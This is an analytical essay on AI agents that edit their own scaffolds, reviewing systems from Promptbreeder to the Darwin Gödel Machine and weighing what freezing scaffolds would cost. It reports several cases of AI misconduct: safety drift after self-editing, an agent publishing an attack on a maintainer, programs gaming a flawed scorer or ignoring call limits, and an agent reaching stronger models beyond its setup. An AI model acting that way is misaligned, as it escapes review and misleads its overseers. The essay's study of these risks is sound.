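# How much AI agents gain from editing their own scaffolds, and what freezing the scaffolds would cost

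## What is an agent's scaffold, and what would freezing it rule out?

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a program or carry anything over from one conversation to the next. A language model agent combines a model with software that makes these things possible. This software, called the agent's scaffold, sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions requested in its output, feeds the results back in, and repeats this until the work is done. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and Σ is the scaffold, which it divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many papers from 2026 say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Some writers use one word for what a developer assembles beforehand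 and the other for the program that runs it, but this distinction is hard to maintain because, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, the running program keeps rebuilding what the developer assembled.

A scaffold consists of text and code, so a model that can write both can write scaffolds, including its own. Some developers let agents edit their own scaffolds and report large gains on benchmarks. One proposed safeguard would forbid this once an agent is doing real work. The loss in ability from such a rule can be much smaller than the gains that developers report.

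### One coding task, step by step

The web framework Django once had a small bug that let new usernames end in a line break. Its username check used a text pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix changes two places in one file, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the fix because the bug is one of the benchmark's tasks.

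Suppose an agent gets this bug report and its scaffold works like that of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools with their descriptions and arguments, a note on permissions, any standing instructions from the user's files, the current folder and, at the end, the bug report. The model's first reply is probably a tool call, a structured request to run a command, here a search of the code for the username check. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now includes the faulty pattern, so the model can reply with a second tool call that changes it, then perhaps a third that runs some tests. The loop stops when the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call. In that message the model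 reports that the bug is gone, and the main result of the run is the changed file.

A longer task would produce more text than fits in the context window, the most text a model can process in one call. Once the history passes a set length, Codex CLI replaces it with a shorter version.

Nearly every step here depends on something an editor could change. The editor could add a line to the instructions about reproducing a bug before touching the code. A tool that prints whole files could print numbered ranges of lines instead. A memory file could record which command runs Django's tests. The control code could make three attempts and choose among them, or keep the agent working while a test fails. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts the checks that run automatically around each model call, and settings such as temperature, which governs how random the model's output is. None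 of these edits changes the model's weights.

The prompt in the Django task grew with every tool result, but the scaffold did not change. Ren and colleagues distinguish this working state, which an agent normally discards when the task ends, from changes meant to outlast the task. Only lasting changes count as self-editing. An agent that writes down a plan for the current bug is doing ordinary work, but it edits its scaffold if it saves that plan to a file the scaffold loads in later sessions. Freezing the scaffold therefore leaves an agent free to plan, retry and write throwaway scripts within a task, but stops it from carrying changes over to later tasks. The freeze has to cover instruction files as well as program code, because a scaffold that reads its instructions from a file at the start of each session is not frozen if the agent has permission to write to that file.

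### Hand-written, searched and self-edited scaffolds

The most familiar kind is the hand-written fixed scaffold. Engineers write its prompts, tools and loop, and it changes when they release a new version.

Developer-time search automates the engineers' part. A program starts from an initial scaffold, called the seed agent, proposes changes, scores each changed version on tasks the developer chose, and builds on the promising ones. The model or agent that writes the changes is called the editor. The editor may stay the same throughout, or it may be the agent that the search is changing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, coding agents rewrote their own code inside a sandbox, which is self-editing in the full sense. But this all happens before deployment, so the developer can then freeze the best-scoring version and ship it like a scaffold written by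 people.

Runtime editing happens later, while the agent does real tasks for users. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, reads its character and ground rules from a text file at the start of every session. The standard version of that file, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, tells the agent that the file "is yours to evolve" and asks it to inform the user of any change. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents of this kind that install the tools they need and record what they learn. Cloudflare documents an experimental agent that edits its own scaffold's code.

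People often confuse these arrangements, partly because "self-improving agent" can refer either to a developer's search for a better scaffold before deployment or to an assistant that rewrites its notes on a user's computer. A rule against runtime editing would stop the assistant from rewriting its notes but would still allow the developer's search. A large gain from that search is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the rule would greatly reduce performance. A developer may also combine the two by searching for a good scaffold, deploying it, and letting the agent keep editing it.

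### Why some want runtime editing forbidden

An agent that rewrites its own instructions can drift from the goals and limits it had when its developers tested it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its own attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests in a safety test before this process and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt, although its weights were unchanged. That result covers one agent and one model, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline across several models in a simulated household. The lessons in that study came only from harmless tasks, and no model returned to its initial level of safety as lessons accumulated.

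Drift is harder to catch when an agent can edit its own scaffold. Reviewers approve a particular set of prompts, tools and control code, but after the first edit, the agent that is running is no longer the one they approved. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that safety needs checking at every change and again whenever the agent uses the changed material. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) notes that one wrong lasting update can affect many later decisions.

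In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib who had rejected its code. The agent's character file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but its operator did not know when they had first appeared or changed. The maintainer's account, which is in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), leaves open whether the agent or the operator wrote them. Self-editing is therefore only a possible cause of the attack. Nobody could reconstruct the file's history, and reviewers would face the same difficulty.

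Freezing the scaffold keeps the agent's released version fixed, so a safety test run before release still applies to the agent that users get. It does not prevent drift from arising, because a search run during development could pick up the same harmful strategies that Shao and colleagues' agent did.

### The cost of freezing

Let R be the success rate of the best runtime-editing agent, and F the success rate of the best frozen agent, with the same model, the same total budget and the same tasks. Then

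cost of freezing = R − F,

in percentage points (a rise from 20% to 50% is 30 points). Reports of self-editing tend to feature another difference, the gain over the seed agent, and the seed is often deliberately simple. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, began with an agent that had a single prompt and two tools.

The headline gain can be much larger than the loss from freezing. As an invented example, suppose the seed agent solves 20% of tasks, the best scaffold from a developer-time search solves 48% once frozen, and a runtime-editing agent solves 50%. The headline gain is 30 points, but freezing loses only 2, because a developer who forbids runtime editing still keeps the 28 points that the search found. If the search had reached only 30%, the headline gain would still be 30 points, but freezing would lose 20. The loss can't exceed the headline gain, since the developer could always freeze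 the seed itself, but the headline gain is little help in estimating how much smaller the loss is.

In principle, the performance lost by freezing a scaffold cannot be less than zero, because an agent allowed to edit its scaffold can also leave it alone. In an experiment, the measured loss can be negative, either by chance or because the agent's edits did harm.

The subtraction should compare the best agent of each kind. Comparing a runtime-editing agent with a frozen agent whose scaffold nobody has tuned overstates the loss from freezing. The loss is understated if the frozen agent's scaffold comes from a long search while the runtime-editing agent starts from a weak seed. Ideally, both agents would start from the same searched scaffold, and only one could edit it. Since nobody knows the best agent of either kind, any experiment compares the best found so far.

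The "total budget" should include the tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) used by runtime edits, because a frozen agent could spend them on a second attempt at the task. It should also include the search, whose cost per task depends on how much the scaffold is used. A search that costs $10,000 (again an invented figure) adds 10 cents per task if the agent does 100,000 tasks, and $100 per task if it does 100. Freezing would probably reduce performance most where users' tasks differ from those the developer searched on, because an agent that edits its scaffold at runtime can then learn things the search could not have found.

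### Benchmarks and measures

Much of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each from a resolved bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some fixes or task details from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, produced the correct fix for the username bug when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench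 Pro's tasks are broken too. Memorised answers distort a comparison of two scaffolds around the same model less than a comparison of different models, because they help both scaffolds. Still, a task that the model can solve from memory reveals little about which scaffold is better.

Polyglot consists of 225 hard exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in six programming languages. The public leaderboard gives the model a second attempt after showing it which tests the first one failed, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as configuring a system or training a model. Each task comes with an instruction, an isolated software environment, tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark's makers also supply a plain agent, Terminus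 2, that works with any model.

The basic score on all three is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts, which can be far higher. If every attempt at every task had an independent 20% chance of success, pass@5 would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the agent always solved the same 20% of tasks and never the rest, pass@5 would stay at 20%. The extra attempts are also useful only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded, which a user without tests often lacks. Polyglot's leaderboard score is called pass@2, but the agent gets feedback between attempts. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1 without that feedback, so their scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

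A single run is an unreliable measurement, because the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If each of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks were a coin toss, the score would have a standard deviation of about 5 points from run to run. Real agents vary less, since they solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never, but a 2-point drop would still be easy to miss. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random error slowly, and it takes four runs to halve it.

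A scaffold can overfit the tasks on which the search scored it. Repetition does not help with this, so a test needs held-out tasks, which gave the search no feedback and were not used to choose its winner. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, divides Terminal-Bench 2 into 36 development tasks and 53 final test tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. Runtime editing complicates this because the agent is supposed to learn from the tasks it meets in deployment. A fair test can allow that learning if each task's score comes from an attempt made before the agent has had any feedback on that task.

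## What did the first self-editing systems gain?

Researchers designed programs that rewrite themselves long before language models existed. In the early 1980s, a system called EURISKO could change its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on a user to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules by hand. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of its code once it had a mathematical proof that the change was an improvement. In the systems of 2023 and 2024, a language model proposed a change, and the system used a score on a set of questions, rather than a proof, to decide what to do with it.

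Four of those systems show what this approach could do at the time. They ran on PaLM 2-L, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models replaced these long ago, so the systems' scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Promptbreeder

At Google DeepMind, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, used PaLM 2-L to breed prompts by trial and selection. The search could change only text. It kept a population of 50 units, each with two task prompts, which the model applies to a question one after the other, and one mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task prompts. The seed was a one-line description of the task, such as "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". To fill the population, the model reworded that line again and again, each time with a randomly drawn mutation prompt and a randomly drawn piece of general advice such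 as "Let's think step by step". The search then repeated three steps for 20 to 30 generations:

1. Pair up the units at random and score each one on 100 training questions.
2. In each pair, copy the better unit over the worse one.
3. Change the copy with one of nine operators, picked at random.

The basic operator gives the model a mutation prompt M followed by a task prompt P and uses the output as the new task prompt, P′ = LLM(M + P). Another operator rewrites the mutation prompt itself, M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is the fixed text "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". It immediately applies the new mutation prompt to a task prompt, so a better mutation prompt can produce a higher-scoring task prompt.

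On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the best evolved prompt was the single word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9%. The best hand-written prompt on the same model, a version of Plan-and-Solve that asks for a plan before the solution, scored 60.5%. OPRO, a simpler automatic prompt search, reached 80.2%. On a test of recognising hate speech, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, against 80% for a one-line instruction.

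Plan-and-Solve also uses two prompts in sequence, so the evolved prompts did not beat it by making more model calls per question. They may have won partly because the hand-written prompts suited a different model. In its original tests, on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Plan-and-Solve scored 65.4% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. On PaLM 2-L it scored 50.1%, about what guessing would achieve. Promptbreeder's 71.8% is therefore about 22 points above Plan-and-Solve's score on PaLM 2-L, but only about 6 points above its score on text-davinci-003.

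### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Promptbreeder could change the wording of its rewriting instructions, but not the program around them. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, made that program the thing to improve. Their improver is a short Python program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions of the code, and returns the version with the highest score. Since an improver is also a piece of code, it can take itself as input. Its score is then the average quality of the solutions it produces for a chosen task. With I₀ for the seed improver, û for that average and L for the model, each round computes

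Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The seed improver only requests several candidates and keeps the best. GPT-4 wrote more elaborate improvers. Many kept a list of the best attempts so far and tried to improve those, and some used genetic algorithms. One improver, produced after ten rounds, adjusted the model's temperature according to whether lower or higher temperatures had recently worked better.

The main test task was to find a hidden rule in noisy data. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label that records whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the true labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs, measured on held-out instances, rose over the first three rounds. A hand-written improver that greedily used up its allowance of model calls scored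 64.2%. Zelikman and colleagues then applied one of the better improvers, without further changes, to five other problems. It beat the seed on all five, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on 3-SAT logic puzzles.

The same procedure lowered the average score when it used the weaker GPT-3.5. Only 3 of 25 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code implemented them wrongly or too simply. Some of its strategies, such as replacing random strings in the code, did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver. In other runs, the search settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which prevented further improvement. Scores with Mixtral, an open-weight model, fell more slowly, in part because most of its changes were small and harmless.

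Even with GPT-4, a higher score did not always mean a better program. A flaw in the scoring code gave one program an accuracy of over 1,000% because it returned its predictions in an unexpected array shape. When the experimenters did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the search favoured them.

### Meta Agent Search

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) kept the editor fixed but had it write whole agents. Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, is also commonly called ADAS, the paper's name for the research area. GPT-4o writes the agents, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 runs inside them. Each agent is a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer, so it can contain any prompts, any number of model calls and any control flow.

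The search starts from an archive of hand-written agents. One reasons step by step before answering (chain of thought). Another samples five such answers and combines them, for instance by a vote (self-consistency). In each round the editor reads the archive and its scores, describes a new design, writes the code and revises it twice. The new agent then answers validation questions, with up to five repairs if it crashes. It enters the archive with its score, even a poor one, because a weak agent may contain an idea that a later one can use. The search stops after 25 or 30 rounds, depending on the benchmark.

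In ARC puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The best agent the search found for small ARC puzzles writes five candidate programs, runs them on the example grids and keeps those that get at least one example right. Four simulated critics, including an "Efficiency Expert" and a "Readability Expert", comment on each candidate. The agent revises each candidate three times, then produces a final answer from the best three. It solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, while the best hand-written agent solved 8.0%.

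To avoid repetition, the printed code splits all the comments into words, discards duplicates and joins the remaining words in arbitrary order, so the revising model receives a jumble. The repeated attempts and the checks against the example grids probably contributed more than the critics' advice, although Hu and colleagues credit the agent's elaborate feedback.

### Gödel Agent

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, removed the fixed editor. Their agent, named after Schmidhuber's machine, reads its own code from the memory of a running Python process and overwrites parts of it there. It starts with four actions:

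- inspect its current code;
- test its question-answering routine on validation questions;
- rewrite any of its code;
- call its improvement routine again.

The code the agent can rewrite includes its own improvement routine. GPT-4o does the editing and GPT-3.5 answers the questions, at first by plain chain of thought. The agent starts with some human ideas, since its instructions suggest techniques to explore, such as holding debates between models and assigning different roles. For each benchmark, Yin and colleagues ran six separate cycles of up to 30 rounds and then tested the optimised agent.

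They used four of the benchmarks from Hu and colleagues' earlier paper and copied the scores of all competing agents from it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for DROP, where the score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Best hand-written agent | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 28.0 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
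| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 65.4 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Both searches gained a lot on MGSM and DROP. On MMLU and GPQA they beat the best hand-written agent by only 3 to 5 points, and the 95% intervals, about ±3 points, overlap. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge these harder questions require, which rearranging prompts and calls cannot supply. An unrestricted version of Gödel Agent reached 90.6% on MGSM and 55.7% on GPQA, but mainly because it had begun calling stronger models such as GPT-4o.

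The program that Gödel Agent wrote for MGSM is surprisingly simple. It asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step solutions, with instructions to verify each step and answer with an integer, and returns the most common answer. This is self-consistency with slightly different instructions. The hand-written version of self-consistency had scored 28.2%, and Gödel Agent's program scored 36 points higher with the same model and the same number of samples. Small details such as wording and answer format probably explain much of the difference. If so, an engineer who had looked at the baseline's wrong answers might have achieved a good part of the gain by hand.

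### Did editing the editor help?

Promptbreeder, STOP and Gödel Agent can all change how they make changes, to different degrees. Promptbreeder rewrites its mutation prompts but never its selection procedure. STOP rewrites the whole improver, and Gödel Agent can rewrite everything. Meta Agent Search keeps its editor fixed. Hu and colleagues left making the editor editable to future work, and the Darwin Gödel Machine took up that idea in 2025.

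Fernando and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a system benefits from rewriting the prompts it uses to edit other prompts. They removed Promptbreeder's self-referential parts one at a time, and scores fell in nearly every case. But the most valuable part was the initial rewording of the task description, which happens before the search has edited any of these "mutation prompts". Rewriting the mutation prompts appears to help, but less than that first step.

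The published comparisons for STOP don't show whether using an edited improver to make further edits helps. In the first round, the human-written seed improver writes a new improver, so edited improvers do the editing only from the second round on. Testing their effect would require a comparison with runs in which the seed improver does the editing in every round. Zelikman and colleagues compared their improvers with the unedited seed and with simple hand-written alternatives, but neither comparison separates the benefit of an edited improver from the benefit of more rounds of search. The GPT-3.5 results do show a drawback, since a bad edit to the improver also spoils later edits.

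Yin and colleagues also removed parts of their agent, but only tools it had at the start. On MGSM, the score dropped from 64.2% to 49.4% without error handling and to 50.8% without a step for thinking before acting. Either loss is larger than Gödel Agent's lead of about 11 points over Meta Agent Search, so that lead is weak evidence that an editable improvement routine helps. The two systems also differ in their seeds, instructions and the feedback their editors see. A proper test would have locked Gödel Agent's improvement routine and changed nothing else. Of 100 trials on MGSM, 4 ended in a crash, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement routine.

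### What the comparisons left out

Most of the winning agents used more computation per question than the agents they beat. Going by its code, the best ARC agent can make up to 41 model calls for one puzzle: 5 for the first candidates, 20 for comments, 15 for revisions and 1 for the final answer. The self-consistency baseline took 5 samples. Gödel Agent's program for DROP requests 15 answers, five from each of three roles, while plain chain of thought requests one. Hu and colleagues did not test self-consistency with 41 samples to see how much of the gap would remain. Yin and colleagues did sample the seed's prompt 30 times and found that accuracy on MGSM stayed near 30%, but they scored each sample separately instead of combining the answers by a vote.

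The scores also don't account for the cost of the search. With Promptbreeder's settings, a run would answer between 100,000 and 150,000 questions, at two model calls each, if the search rescores every unit in each generation. Yin and colleagues put the cost of Meta Agent Search at $300 and the cost of a complete 30-round run of their own agent at about $15. Most of these benchmarks used 800 test questions, so $300 comes to about 38 cents per question, which would have bought many extra samples from GPT-3.5. Other researchers later analysed the costs of ADAS-style search in more detail.

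It is harder to assess how much luck contributed to the gains, because a search that goes well once may go badly the next time. Of Gödel Agent's 100 trials on MGSM, 14 ended with an agent worse than the seed. Zelikman and colleagues averaged their results over several complete searches. Hu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues report intervals for how much a finished agent's score might vary with the sample of test questions, but not for how much the result might vary if someone repeated the search. Fernando and colleagues give no error ranges for their main results.

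A further problem with the ARC result is that Hu and colleagues used the 60 test puzzles to choose the winners. They ran every discovered agent on the puzzles and picked the three with the best scores to try on other models. The puzzles therefore no longer count as held-out tasks, and selection noise has probably raised the 13.7%. The gap between 13.7% and 8.0% is three to four puzzles out of 60.

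### Every tested scaffold was frozen

Despite these gaps, the four systems showed that an automated search could beat the prompts and simple agents that researchers were writing by hand. The gains on MGSM and DROP are too large to be explained by which test questions were sampled, and two different search methods produced them. It is less certain how far this result extends. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those of expert engineers, and Yin and colleagues did not compare Gödel Agent with the most complex hand-built systems, which people had developed over months or years.

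These results are not evidence for runtime editing, because the reported scores in all four cases are for the fixed prompt or program that the editing produced. Each system did that editing beforehand, using questions with known answers or a scoring function. The STOP paper describes the search as an expensive "pre-optimization" step whose benefits come later. Gödel Agent does change code in a running process, but Yin and colleagues measured its test scores only after the changes had stopped. Hu and colleagues mention continued improvement after deployment only as a direction for future work.

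A developer who forbids runtime editing could therefore have kept all these gains. Gödel Agent's attempt at the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, is an extreme case. After six failed attempts to improve its prompts, the agent replaced the language model with a short program that tries every combination. The program solved all the puzzles and needs neither further editing nor a language model. On harder tasks, an agent that kept editing might have outperformed a frozen one, but none of the four studies let an agent keep editing during the test, so they provide no estimate of how much performance would be lost by freezing.

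## What did the Darwin Gödel Machine gain, and from what?

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that a coding agent had raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0% by rewriting its own code. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), is still the standard comparison for later ones. In the DGM, the same agent solves the coding tasks and edits the scaffold. Editing a scaffold is itself a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues expected an agent that got better at one to get better at the other.

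### How the search works

The seed agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other can only display or replace whole files. The search keeps an archive of agents that starts with only the seed. It adds to the archive over 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent.

The program first draws a parent at random from the archive. An agent i with score αᵢ (between 0 and 1) and nᵢ working children has the weight

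wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 and equals one half at a score of 50%. The second factor favours agents with few children. An invented archive of three agents shows the effect:

| Agent | Score | Children | Sigmoid | Weight | Chance of selection |
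|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

Agent A has the best score, but the search has already tried it four times, so B is the most likely parent. Even C has a small chance of being chosen.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, which includes the log of the attempt, the failed patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It then describes one improvement to the parent, in the style of an issue filed with a software project. The parent works on that issue by editing a copy of its own code, and the edited copy becomes the child.

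Because o1 is shown the hidden tests, it could cheat by proposing code that contains the answers. Zhang and colleagues instructed it to propose improvements that would help with any repository, and they found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and the changes.

The search tests each child in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a child first attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to the full set of 200. The search discards children that can no longer edit code and keeps all the others, even those that score worse than their parents. Keeping the weaker children mattered, because the best agent's lineage includes two edits, at iterations 4 and 56, that lowered the score.

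### What the scores cover

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, both edited the agents' code and solved the tasks. The best agent the run found could view a range of lines and replace a piece of text, while the seed agent had to work with whole files. It also tried again if its patch was empty or changed only test files, and it could use a model to choose among several solutions. The better agents generally cost more per task than the seed. As with the earlier systems, the final score is for an agent whose code had stopped changing.

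The 200 test tasks are an unbalanced sample of the benchmark's 500. According to the published list, 153 come from Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, 22 from the astronomy library Astropy, and none from the benchmark's other nine projects. The search used all 200 to rank its leading candidates, so none are held-out tasks, and selection noise has probably raised the 50.0% somewhat. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reuses the 50 tasks of the middle stage, half from Django and half from Sphinx.

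On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the scaffold edits and the cheaper o3-mini attempted the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225. If the best agent did equally well on those 50 in both evaluations, it solved about 29% of the other 175, a gain of about 14 points, compared with 24 on the search set.

### How much came from editing the editor?

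Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. In one control, the seed agent writes every change, whichever agent is the parent, so the editor never improves. In a greedy version, the parent is always the best agent so far. Another version has no archive and keeps only the newest agent that can still edit code.

| Search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (search exercises) |
|---|---|---|
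| None (the seed agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed editor | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Even with an editor that could not edit itself, the search gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, about 60% of the full gain in each case.

Editing the editor also helped little without a sensible choice of parent agents. The search without an archive let each agent edit the next, and it ended within 3 points of the seed. The greedy search also let each agent edit the next, and it scored about the same as a search that used a fixed editor with the whole archive. Nobody ran a greedy search with a fixed editor, so it is unclear whether the benefits of editing the editor and of choosing parents well simply add up.

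The full system may have led partly because it broke fewer agents. Over 80 iterations on SWE-bench, 51.3% of its children (about 41) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (about 26) under the fixed editor. The fixed editor had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, which can easily damage a program. A developer could have given the seed a better editing tool at the start, and the control can't show how much of the 11-point lead on SWE-bench would then have remained.

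The full SWE-bench run also cost more, at about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the fixed-editor run and the run without an archive. All three had the same number of iterations, but an agent that fails the first 10 tasks costs little to test, so a search with more working agents is more expensive. The fixed-editor search improved early and then levelled off, so another $12,000 might not have closed the gap. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of the self-edited editor from any effect of the extra spending.

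The SWE-bench search ran only once. Its lead over the fixed editor is 22 tasks out of 200, which is more than luck in the final test would usually produce, but a second search could end with a different result. Three full runs on Polyglot are somewhat reassuring, since they averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. However, Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for the controls, and the 10-point lead over the fixed editor on Polyglot amounts to five exercises. A self-edited editor probably helped the DGM, but the estimate of 10 or 11 points is rough.

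### The seed was weak

In OpenHands, an open-source scaffold written by people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, compared with the seed's 20.0%. OpenHands was then the best open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The DGM's best agent scored 30 points above its seed and 1 point below OpenHands. It is impressive that an automated search got that far from so little, but a developer who used OpenHands and never let it edit its own scaffold would have lost none of those 30 points. By late 2025, the leading agents on the public leaderboard solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026).

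On Polyglot, the best agent clearly beat Aider, a hand-written coding assistant whose developer uses the benchmark to evaluate it.

Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the finished scaffolds. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks in the seed and 59.5% in the DGM's agent, a larger gain than with the model used in the search. Surprisingly, the newer model had done no better in the seed than its predecessor. The seed scaffold was evidently limiting its performance, and much of the 40-point gain probably came from removing that limit. With o3-mini, the same change of scaffold raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0%.

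The Polyglot agent, which the search had tuned with o3-mini, hardly helped the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 35.6% to 36.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3%, a gain of three exercises out of 225 each. Most Polyglot exercises involve writing a solution from scratch in one file, so a tool that replaces whole files is much less of a handicap there. The seed seems to have held back o3-mini for some other reason, perhaps how that model used the tools. Swapping the model also raised the score more than the search did, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unedited seed scored higher than o3-mini in the best scaffold the search had found.

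Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. Their SWE-bench results support this, but their Polyglot results give it little support. Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, which raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

### A similar gain under a five-minute limit

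Shortly before the DGM appeared, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reported that its agent, SICA, rose from 17% to 53% on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this result and the DGM's each cover only part of the benchmark. Like the DGM, SICA ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its seed agent was more elaborate than the DGM's, with several sub-agents and an "overseer", a model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck. But it too could change a file only by overwriting it.

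SICA has no separate model to diagnose failures. In each of 15 iterations, the best agent so far studies the archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and makes it. "Best" refers to a utility that combines success, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 seconds)).

If an agent reaches the 300-second limit, the program stops it and halves its utility. An agent that solves a problem in two minutes for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. An agent that has done equally good work for the same money when time runs out gets (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35. By this formula, an agent that gave up immediately, at no cost, would get 0.5.

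Five minutes is short for a SWE-bench task. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have lowered the seed's score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. Some of the 36-point gain is therefore a gain in speed, which would have raised the score less under a longer limit. The scores also varied widely between iterations. The agent solved 47% of the tasks at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13, 53% at iteration 14 and 51% at iteration 15, and the headline figure is the highest of these. The whole run cost about $7,000.

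In a second experiment, on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), self-editing helped little. The agent could pass these questions to o3-mini, which scores 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself. The seed agent averaged 76%, so its scaffold added nothing to the model's performance. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra reasoning steps written into the scaffold interrupted the model's chain of thought.

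"A Self-Improving Coding Agent" compares SICA with its own earlier versions, but not with a search in which the initial agent made every edit, so its results do not isolate the benefit of letting the edited agent make later edits. The closest substitute for that comparison is the DGM's greedy control, which Zhang and colleagues designed to imitate SICA's method.

### Is a better coder a better editor?

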